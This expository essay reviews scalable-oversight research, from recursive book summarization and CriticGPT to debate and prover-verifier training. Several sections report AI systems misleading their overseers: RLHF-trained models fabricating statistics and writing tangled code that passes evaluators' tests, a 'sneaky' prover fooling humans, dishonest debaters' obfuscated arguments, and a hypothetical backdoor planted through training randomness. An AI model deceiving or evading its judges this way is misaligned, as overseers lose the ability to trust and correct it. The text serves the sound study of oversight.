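Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words. Each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much if labelers had read the books in full.

A simple program cuts the book into short sections, and the model summarizes each one. The program joins the summaries of about ten to thirteen sections, the model summarizes the combined text, and this repeats until one summary covers the whole book. Three rounds of combining were enough for books of several hundred thousand words. The training followed OpenAI's earlier work on Reddit posts, except that the labelers also wrote the example summaries. At the upper stages, the labelers read the model's summaries of the parts instead of the book, so they could judge a summary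 of several chapters in a few minutes.

Wu and colleagues say their method can count as recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help people evaluate the higher ones. They also call it a version of iterated amplification, which seems a better fit because the program divided up the summarizing as well as the evaluation. At the upper stages, the model therefore saw no more of the book than the labelers did.

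Labelers could not catch some errors because they judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which at the upper stages was a set of other summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler at the next stage would have had no reason to doubt it.

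The team tested the finished system on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

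The ratings also give some evidence on whether errors accumulate. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries at any single stage, which the researchers attribute to mistakes adding up. Models trained on only one second-stage summary per book and the sections beneath it did about as well as models trained on every stage, though training on the upper stages should have helped. The last model trained on all the stages was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible cause is that each new model trained on summaries written by an older model but then worked from its own. The researchers didn't measure this effect systematically, and they chose the order of training by intuition, so a better procedure might have helped more.

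The project did settle whether comparing summaries is a better use of labelers' time than writing them, which the Reddit experiments had left open. On single sections, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and each comparison took about a third as long as writing a summary.

### Critiques written by a model

A summary of the parts helps a judge who has no time to read the text, but a judge who has read it may need different help, such as a list of the answer's flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write such lists.

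The task was to summarize one aspect of a text. In one example, the question asks for the setting of a story about a quiet king, which ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". The model answers that the story is set in a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique points out that the setting is a video game. The researchers collected more than 6,000 of these questions and had labelers write summaries, critiques and improved summaries for the model to imitate. The same model learned to answer and to criticize, so its critiques should be able to draw on the same knowledge as its answers.

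In the main experiment, labelers had to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half of them saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labelers with help listed about 50% more flaws in about the same time. They mostly adopted the model's critiques unchanged. With help, labelers found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 54% and 5.6 without help.

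Those numbers would also rise if labelers were accepting bad critiques. The deliberately misleading summaries provided a check, because their writers knew what the flaw was. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged whether the other criticisms were fair, and accepted about the same share in both groups (71% with help and 73% without). So labelers with help found more real flaws, though most of the additional ones were minor and concerned things the summary had left out.

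Saunders and colleagues caution that their result may not carry over to tasks where people need help, because their task takes a person ten minutes at most and isn't very hard. They also report that their model's critiques were less helpful than those people wrote. They had first tried having labelers compare two answers with the model's help, but found that task harder to work with. Reward models usually train on such comparisons, and a labeler who finds more flaws in one answer won't necessarily choose the better of two.

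### Flaws a model can detect but doesn't point out

A critic model is only useful if its critiques report the flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of choosing between a pair of answers to the same question. In the first, the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower estimate wins. In the second, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how serious the criticism is, and the answer with the milder criticism wins. If the first method picks better answers, the model can detect flaws that its critiques don't convey.

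This happened with the summaries and with a logic puzzle. The critiques did better on six-digit addition and a reading comprehension test. With the summaries, the gap stayed about the same as the models got larger, although larger models were better at criticizing their own work. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they don't put into words.

Part of the gap may have a less worrying explanation. A model might recognize a careless labeler's writing style and guess that the answer is flawed without having found any flaw to report. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the gap surprisingly small and said his team had since struggled to produce a clean example of it, even with a set of programming problems made for the purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap didn't shrink in larger models.

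### The place of assistance in OpenAI's plan

By then these experiments were part of OpenAI's strategy. In August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published the company's plan for alignment research. In his essay, Leike sums up the approach as perfecting RLHF, using AI to assist human evaluation, and automating alignment research.

He wrote that the critique result had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling, because the help made a large difference even though the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard. He thought this might be because the labelers weren't very careful, or because fairly weak models are already good at noticing random flaws. If the labelers were careless, a model that makes them more careful is valuable, but the result doesn't show that a model can help a careful expert who has reached the limit of what they understand.

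The plan also expected less of recursive reward modeling than the 2018 agenda had. DeepMind's question in 2018 was whether the method could scale to agents that are superhuman in many domains. Leike wrote that it won't scale indefinitely and doesn't need to. It only has to let people supervise an AI system that does alignment research, which can then help with the rest. Such a system could be narrow, cut off from the internet, and only as well aligned as the research requires. Leike acknowledged that people would have to examine its output especially closely, because its research would shape the next generation of AI systems and so give it a way to gain power.

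This makes the question of how people can judge AI output more urgent, since the first work they would need AI help to evaluate is research on controlling AI. It also explains why OpenAI's next large experiment was about computer code, which alignment researchers write a lot of.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

Anthropic studied how to measure whether AI assistance works when a task is too hard for people to judge. Ajeya Cotra had proposed a method called sandwiching in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get good results from the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

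In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant trained with RLHF. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

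| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, combined by a weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored much higher than either the model alone or people without assistance. They did this by learning where the model was weak. They trusted it on facts but not on arithmetic, asked about each answer choice separately, restarted the conversation to check whether its answers were consistent, and asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

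But the study had only ten participants, five on each task. The researchers excluded the best participant in each group because those two did well without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The exclusion was reasonable because the design requires people who lack the skill being tested, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it makes cases where the assistant doesn't help harder to see.

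Their simplified version also left out some of the hardest parts of the problem. No experts took part, and the expert score for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of experts would do. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked, unlike people working on a task without known answers. They seem to have learned little from this feedback, because their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. The team didn't train any model on the answers.

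The assistant also raised participants' average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. They went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident. Some didn't know enough to check the assistant's claims and accepted false ones that sounded plausible. Even when the participants' combined vote was as confident as it could be, it was wrong about a fifth of the time. A reward model trained on answers like these would learn the plausible errors too.

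### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested critiques on real-world coding tasks. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family that pointed out problems in code written by ChatGPT. Unlike the 2022 critic, which learned only by imitation, CriticGPT also learned from human preferences.

The team trained the critic on data from a procedure it called tampering. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described it as if they had caught it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used the rankings to train the critic with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique identified it. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about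 which critique was better, and critics trained without the altered code did much worse.

The critic found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when reviewing the code themselves. Those contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also invented more problems than people did. When contractors edited its review, the result covered more real problems than a review by a person alone and contained fewer invented ones than the critic's review alone.

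The method worked to some extent outside programming. OpenAI ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer together with the critique, and in 24% of cases lowered the rating substantially. When second labelers rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged, but the critic did find errors that the ordinary process had missed.

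The team also returned to the gap between detecting flaws and stating them, training separate models to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the 10% of cases where the best of these detectors was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that a detector doesn't capture all of a model's knowledge. If so, the 2022 method may have understated how much critics leave out, because it used the detector to measure that knowledge.

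### Whether critiques make verdicts more accurate

All of these results show that people find more problems when they have help. Reward modeling needs people to pick the better answer more often, which is slightly different. CriticGPT's developers mostly assumed that finding more problems would lead to better choices, but they tested this directly in several experiments on one kind of task, described in an appendix.

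They used difficult competition-style programming problems, with automatic tests to check solutions. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, each with a critique from the model. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. The researchers report "broadly negative results". Contractors with critiques did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

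In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk given in July 2024 after he had left OpenAI, Leike (2024) called the experiment "the real test" of the critique project and its outcome a "resounding 'maybe'". Accuracy was higher on average with the critic, but he called the result inconclusive because the difference might all be noise. He hoped that repeating the experiment with a stronger model would show a clearer effect.

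His summary is more optimistic than the paper's, but both describe the same data. The test was hard for the critic. The researchers had to generate many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool a contractor, while the critic had one attempt at each of those and was an early version without the search procedure that made the final CriticGPT more thorough. But a critic would face something similar in real use, because reinforcement learning also tries many outputs and keeps the ones that get past the judge. A critic that only works on ordinary mistakes would therefore be of limited use during training.

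Nobody on the project trained a new model on assisted judgments. McAleese and colleagues say that the ideal experiment would compare a coding model trained with assisted labels to one trained with ordinary labels, but that this would have been too expensive. They add that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, which the policy could learn to exploit if they are consistent. They call critiques "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling and say they don't know whether critiques can be used effectively for the later steps.

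### Training answers to be easier to check

Another approach is to make the work easier to judge instead of assisting the judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write easy-to-check solutions to grade-school math problems.

They first showed why this might be necessary by rewarding a model only for correct final answers, which were checked automatically (a verifiable reward). The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same question in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

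Their alternative trains two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct. The researchers tell the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns it for wrong ones that do. In the version that worked best, the verifier's scores are shifted so that the average solution gets zero, and anything below average earns −1. A solution that scores 0.8 after the shift earns 0.8 if it fits the role and −0.8 if it doesn't. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including those that fooled earlier verifiers.

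Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. Contractors also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, although the training had used the small verifier and no human judgments. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those from before training. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

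The training also made the sneaky prover better at misleading people, which shows that learning to fool a small verifier can carry over to humans. As the rounds went on, its mistakes became subtler and contractors caught fewer of them, though the researchers warn that this part of the human study was a pilot with design flaws. The sneaky prover could be useful, for example to supply realistic errors for training critics.

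In his talk, Leike said the improvement in human accuracy surprised him because the models were small and the problems easy. He also said the method fell quite far short of what the model could do. He thought the team's obvious mistake was having the prover write its reasoning in the text that the verifier checked. The model could instead reason privately and then write a clear solution, but the team had not tried this.

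A bigger limitation of the experiment as a test of scalable oversight is that both models learned from the known answers to the math problems. The researchers left tasks without known answers for later. The human judges also had no AI assistant, and instead judged solutions that training had made clearer.

Debate would also give judges an argument against each answer. According to Kirchner and colleagues, earlier studies of debate had mixed results. Alicia Parrish and others found that debate between people didn't make time-limited judges more accurate. Julian Michael and others found that it worked better than hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and others found that training models to be more persuasive debaters helped both human and AI judges. These studies mostly used questions about stories that the judges hadn't read, so the debaters'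 advantage was access to the text. An agent that outperforms its users would instead have an advantage in skill.

### The experiments against the five conditions

The table compares the five experiments with the conditions for a full test of recursive reward modeling.

| Experiment | 1. Reward modeling trains the assistant | 2. People judge with its help | 3. Their judgments train the next agent | 4. People can't judge well unaided | 5. Researchers repeat the step and track errors |
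|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: book summaries | Yes, after imitation | Yes, but only against partial summaries | Yes | Partly: they can, but only by reading the book | Partly: several levels, no systematic measurement |
| Saunders and colleagues: critiques of summaries | No, imitation only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bowman and colleagues: sandwiching | Yes, as a general chatbot | Partly: people answer questions and don't judge an agent's work | No | Yes, though on stories only because of a time limit | No |
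| McAleese and colleagues: CriticGPT | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: contractors miss many bugs | No |
| Kirchner and colleagues: prover-verifier training | No, it learns from known answers | No, people see only the solution | No | No, only with a 45-second limit | Partly: repeated rounds, but on the same task |

No experiment fully met condition 5. Only the book project met condition 3, and its labelers could have judged the summaries by reading the books. So none of the five experiments trained an agent on assisted judgments of work that people could not judge alone, which is the case the recursion was designed for. The experiments from 2022 on were further from the full test in one respect, because they mostly measured how much the assistance helped, while the book project had used its labelers' judgments for training over several stages.

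Cost was one reason, and the difficulty of measuring progress was another. In his talk, Leike said that both of the usual ways to measure progress will eventually fail. Researchers can test an outcome directly, as with code, but some outcomes are too dangerous to test. They can also ask better experts, but eventually there will be none. He was more interested in planted flaws, and in models trained to insert flaws or get around the oversight, because researchers would know that an answer had become worse even if they couldn't say how good it was before.

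Planted flaws could make condition 5 easier to meet, but they have to resemble the mistakes models actually make, which Leike said is difficult. For example, the version of CriticGPT without the search procedure did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the bugs contractors inserted.

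## Is judging work easier than doing it?

Contractors found more bugs with CriticGPT's help, but they didn't clearly get better at telling a correct program from a wrong one, which is the skill recursive reward modeling needs. Recursive reward modeling also needs Assumption 2 to hold at every level, meaning that people and their assistants can judge an agent's work more easily than the agent can produce it. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether it does.

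### The argument from puzzles and everyday life

Leike and colleagues partly based the assumption that judging work is easier than doing it on formal problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. They conceded that it fails for yes-or-no questions unless the answer comes with an explanation. For example, an agent asked whether 62,773,913 is a prime number can answer "no" without doing any work, and a checker then has to look for a factor. If the agent must add that the number equals 7,919 × 7,927, the checker only has to multiply, whereas finding those factors by trying the primes in order would take 1,000 divisions.

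The opposite answer is harder to support. "Yes, it's prime" means that no factor exists, and no single multiplication can show that.

In his December 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike used everyday cases to argue that judging work is easier than doing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match or a game of StarCraft, though few of them could play at that level. Otherwise, he reasoned, nobody would watch. Comparing smartphones is much easier than building one. Companies judge employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working, and if those judgments were worthless, companies that skipped them should be outcompeting the rest.

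Peer review is his most quantitative example. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write. Four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them, and 94% of the time on accepting the most highly rated ones.

The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks because committees reject most submissions. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree on 62.5% of them on average. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike accepts that review is noisy, and he claims only that judging whether a paper should get into NeurIPS is easier than writing one that does, whether or not the paper advances science.

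He also lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it's very hard to tell whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Another of his examples is nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label. Buyers would need a laboratory to find out, so the market fills up with bad ones.

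Two of Leike's exceptions to the claim that judging work is easier than doing it bear directly on AI training. The first is work designed to fool the judge. Go programs that play better than any person still lose to simple exploits, and a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor in a new model just by controlling the randomness during its training. A reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it in the training code. The second is code that may contain a trojan. Reviewers can't safely run it to see what happens, and Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

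Leike treats adversarial work as a caveat, but reinforcement learning makes such work fairly common because it favors whatever the judge accepts. Even if an agent doesn't intend to deceive, the errors that remain after training can be the ones its judge can't see.

### Clients who can't recognize good work

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, has argued in several posts against the assumption that judging work is easier than doing it. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that the formal evidence is close to circular because it covers only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. The evidence therefore supports a much weaker claim. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

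In the comments, a defender of the assumption replied that customers don't have to accept every possible program. If they ask for one that stops and get one they can't follow, they can send it back. This is a good answer as long as the customer notices that something is unclear. A skeptic pointed out that an adversary would look for cases that seem clear but aren't. The skeptic also argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. The defender answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

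Wentworth's more practical objection is that the person judging the work may lack the expertise to do so. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Such a client also can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud, and may be satisfied with work that has failed. Wentworth considers this unnoticed failure the worst part, because people fix a process by noticing what goes wrong. In RLHF, he argues, non-experts can't reliably reward expert thinking about alignment because they can't distinguish it from non-expert thinking.

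He recommends that the client learn more about the subject and expects even partial knowledge to help, so his objection is a matter of degree. A commenter on the post defends outsourcing, arguing that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, and imagines an AI trained to explain its answers as usefully as possible. But the commenter concedes that developers could test such explanations only on subjects they understand, so they wouldn't know whether the training carried over to alignment research.

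In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary shopping. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find it was worse than it should be in ways he had never noticed, because manufacturers have no reason to fix faults that don't affect sales. He thinks there is about zero chance that Christiano is basically right that verification is easy, but still sees a significant chance of successfully handing most alignment work over to AI.

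A commenter there objected that when he looks into popular products, he mostly finds clever features he would never have thought of. More importantly, Leike and colleagues worded Assumption 2 as a claim that judging is easier than doing, not that judging is easy, so the household examples do little to weaken it. Someone who buys a mediocre refrigerator is still much better off than if they had tried to build one.

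A buyer who overlooks some of a refrigerator's faults still benefits if it is good in most respects. But a reward model trained on the buyer's choices doesn't penalize faults the buyer missed, so an agent that optimizes for its reward has no reason to avoid them. The agent may even benefit from a fault that saves effort elsewhere. Reward modeling therefore needs judging to be both easier than the work and accurate about everything the agent could sacrifice.

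### Flaws that someone else points out

The defender in the first thread had a better argument. Deciding whether software is secure is extremely hard, but checking a correct claim that it has a particular hole is usually easy. An overseer with AI help would only need to check such claims. The defender had looked at entries from the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognize most of the tricks after someone explained them.

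Leike relies on the same idea in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A person can't reliably judge an entire code base written by a language model. But if a second model points out a possible bug, the person can decide whether it's real much more easily than they could have found it. Recursive reward modeling needs this version of Assumption 2, because the assistant searches for problems and the person judges its small claims.

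A critic can point out flaws, but a user also wants to know whether any are left before relying on the work. Another commenter asked about this. Developers could have a model point out a problem, fix it and repeat until the model finds no more, but that result would be a reason to trust the work only if the model were good enough at finding flaws. How good it must be depends on how hard the remaining flaws are to find, and a 2020 debate experiment suggests that they can be very hard to find.

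### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and human judges, mostly contractors. In *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), they report that dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and that better rules stopped most of them. For example, dishonest debaters used ambiguous words and later picked whichever meaning suited them. To fix this, a new rule let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which didn't know what had been said since.

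They had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a debater defends a false conclusion with a long chain of plausible steps, a few of them wrong. Both sides know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed, and a dishonest debater can say the same about any long, honest argument.

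Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that computers can quickly show is not prime, though nobody is known to have found its factors. The honest debater says that it has prime factors, citing the result of a standard test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it either. The honest debater can say that one of these two claims must be false, but can't always say which, because a debater who could would be able to find a factor by repeating the question with different values of $X$, which nobody can do. The dishonest debater then makes the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its steps must be wrong.

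Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would succeed, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in a short proof would be easier to find than the factors of an enormous number. In the physics arguments, the honest debater had no such difference to point to. Barnes and Christiano constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, including problems about an iceberg and a ball on a string. They started from the answer, found a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong, assumed that claim, and repeated the process. After many rounds, the debater has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

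A simple calculation, which isn't in Barnes and Christiano's post, shows why long arguments are hard to judge. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of checking the wrong one. Long arguments are also hard to trust when they are correct. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps can be only 74% sure of the whole chain, and a judge who is 96% sure of each can be only 29% sure. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up already had about 30 steps with less than half of the detail filled in.

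This undermines the 2018 proposal to make yes-or-no answers easier to judge by adding an explanation. That works if the explanation is short, like the two factors above. For long explanations, finding the flaw can take as much work as solving the original problem. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate and amplification can be trusted only when an argument is small compared with the computation available in training, or still holds despite a few errors. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

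*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a more formal account of the same difficulty. A computation can be short in a form that an AI can judge, but too long for the AI to write out in a form that a person could follow. Debate protocols try to use the short version as a guide to a few parts of the long one, and natural ways of doing that run into obfuscated arguments. The analysis still relies on idealized models, so it explains why obfuscated arguments work but doesn't show how often trained AI systems would use them.

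### Leike's answer

Late in his 2022 essay, Leike responds to the objection "Recursive reward modeling doesn't work", with obfuscated arguments as his first example. He notes that critics mostly target debate or amplification by imitation, and he restates their criticism so that it applies to recursive reward modeling, without claiming that his method escapes the problem. He writes that recursive reward modeling won't work well on tasks that aren't easier to evaluate than to do, which is why it matters that alignment research is easier to evaluate.

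He then considers a harder case from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check. A hypothetical model predicts biology extremely well but can't explain its predictions. It designs a drug, and no assistant of similar ability can tell people whether the drug is safe. Human trials would be necessary, and even those could miss side effects that appear slowly.

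Leike replies that people can understand why a statistical test for primality works, so a model can persuade them with one. The harder case, he says, is a model with a reliable intuition that a number is prime but no evidence for it. If it wrote code that depended on this intuition, the assistant would point out the missing evidence and people would throw the code away, whether the model was right or trying to sneak in a bug. Throwing away correct code loses efficiency, since people might have to use slower code or do the task themselves.

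He thought alignment research could tolerate a large penalty of this kind, because a research assistant doesn't have to compete in a market. He was also unsure how much the problem mattered in practice, and overall he expected the hardest obstacles to alignment to lie elsewhere.

Rejecting unsupported work is a sensible rule, but it works only when people can see the gaps, and an obfuscated argument has a plausible reason for every step. To be safe, people would have to reject every argument too long for them to check, including the correct ones. They could lose much more by doing this than Leike's example of slower code suggests.

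Several of Leike's other replies also depend on being able to evaluate the work. Some critics worried that a model might learn its own goal and pursue it in new situations. Leike answered that developers could detect this and retrain the model if they still had a reward function they could trust in those situations. Critics also worried that nobody knows how well models generalize. He replied that developers should avoid relying on generalization and have people evaluate everything step by step, with help. Another objection was that AI capable of alignment research would be too dangerous to run. He responded with a less demanding example, an engine that proves mathematical theorems, whose output a simple program can check. His answer on the overlap with ordinary machine learning research doesn't depend on evaluation. He argued that companies will automate that research anyway and that developers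 could then shift computing power to alignment more easily.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In 2022, Leike predicted that models would eventually learn to fool their human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training teaches models to do this even when no one intends it. They compared small language models (about 7 billion parameters) before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks for which they knew the right answers.

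In one task, the model read a long passage from QuALITY, the reading test used in Anthropic's sandwiching study, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program for a competition-style problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write tests and run the program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Each version answered the same 250 questions per task.

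The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. They did not have enough human judgments to train a reward model for programming. A pilot study had shown that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

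| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column counts only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Evaluators approved of the trained models more often, but the models were correct only slightly more often. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

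Carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' higher error rates. People evaluating the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the setup. As a check, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did get better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

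The trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one example, a wrong program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

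The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, it had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On the new models, it did little better than guessing. Detectors that work on deception that was trained in deliberately may therefore miss deception that ordinary training produces.

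The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF than the others, because Wen and colleagues used a pair of tests in place of human judgment. The time limit also matters, because three minutes isn't enough to read the passage properly, and they didn't vary it. But the first reward model was based on judgments people made without a time limit, and that setup produced the largest rise in errors, so giving labelers more time might not have prevented the problem.

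The judges in these experiments had no AI help, so the results don't show that assisted judges would fail. Wen and colleagues observe that, apart from the study by Saunders and colleagues, most research on assistance didn't test it against subtle, misleading errors. Their results do show that judging can become harder even when the questions and the time allowed stay the same. The answers became harder to judge because training had favored those that a similar judge accepted.

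### The tasks for which it holds

The strongest support for Assumption 2 still comes from tasks where a correct result is quick to confirm. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the gap between solving and checking one of the most important ideas in AI, now that reinforcement learning works "in a general sense". His examples include Sudoku and a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build but anyone can quickly try. The website is a weaker example because a visitor can see in minutes that photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

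In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that evaluation problems also slow research on AI capabilities and other valuable work, so many people will try to solve them. But mistakes in those fields may matter less than in alignment, and the solutions may come too late if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

Assumption 2 holds in a limited form: judging is easier than doing when a flaw leaves evidence the judge can understand and the judge can reject anything unclear without much loss. Puzzles, formal proofs and programs with thorough tests meet both conditions even when the judge has no assistant. Reviewing code or summaries with a good critic often meets the first, because a person can confirm a specific error once the critic has found it. A novel or an everyday chatbot reply also meets both reasonably well, since a missed flaw does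 little harm and readers can mostly see what they care about.

The assumption that judging work is easier than doing it has much less support for work that is acceptable only if it contains no hidden flaw, such as secure software, a safety argument with hundreds of steps or a drug whose side effects appear slowly. It also has little support in fields where the judge lacks the concepts to recognize a mistake even when someone points it out. The agenda's list of tasks that people can't judge directly, such as machine code, corporate networks and new genes, includes a good deal of such work.

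Only some alignment research is easier to judge than to do. If an AI system proved a theorem, people could confirm the proof with a proof checker. They would have no comparable way to check that the theorem was about the right thing, or that a new training method would keep working on a more capable model.

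## 2022 to 2026: how optimizing a learned reward goes wrong

A reward model can mislead an agent even when every human judgment behind it is correct. It learns from a limited number of judgments, and the policy then searches for responses that it scores highly, including those it overrates. Leike and colleagues admitted in 2018 that this kind of reward gaming might be the greatest weakness of their proposal. Their evidence that people could avoid it in practice came from grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, but in one Atari experiment agents exploited a frozen reward model. Nobody had measured how far a policy could be optimized against a given reward model before it began to exploit the model's errors.

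### Overoptimization as a curve

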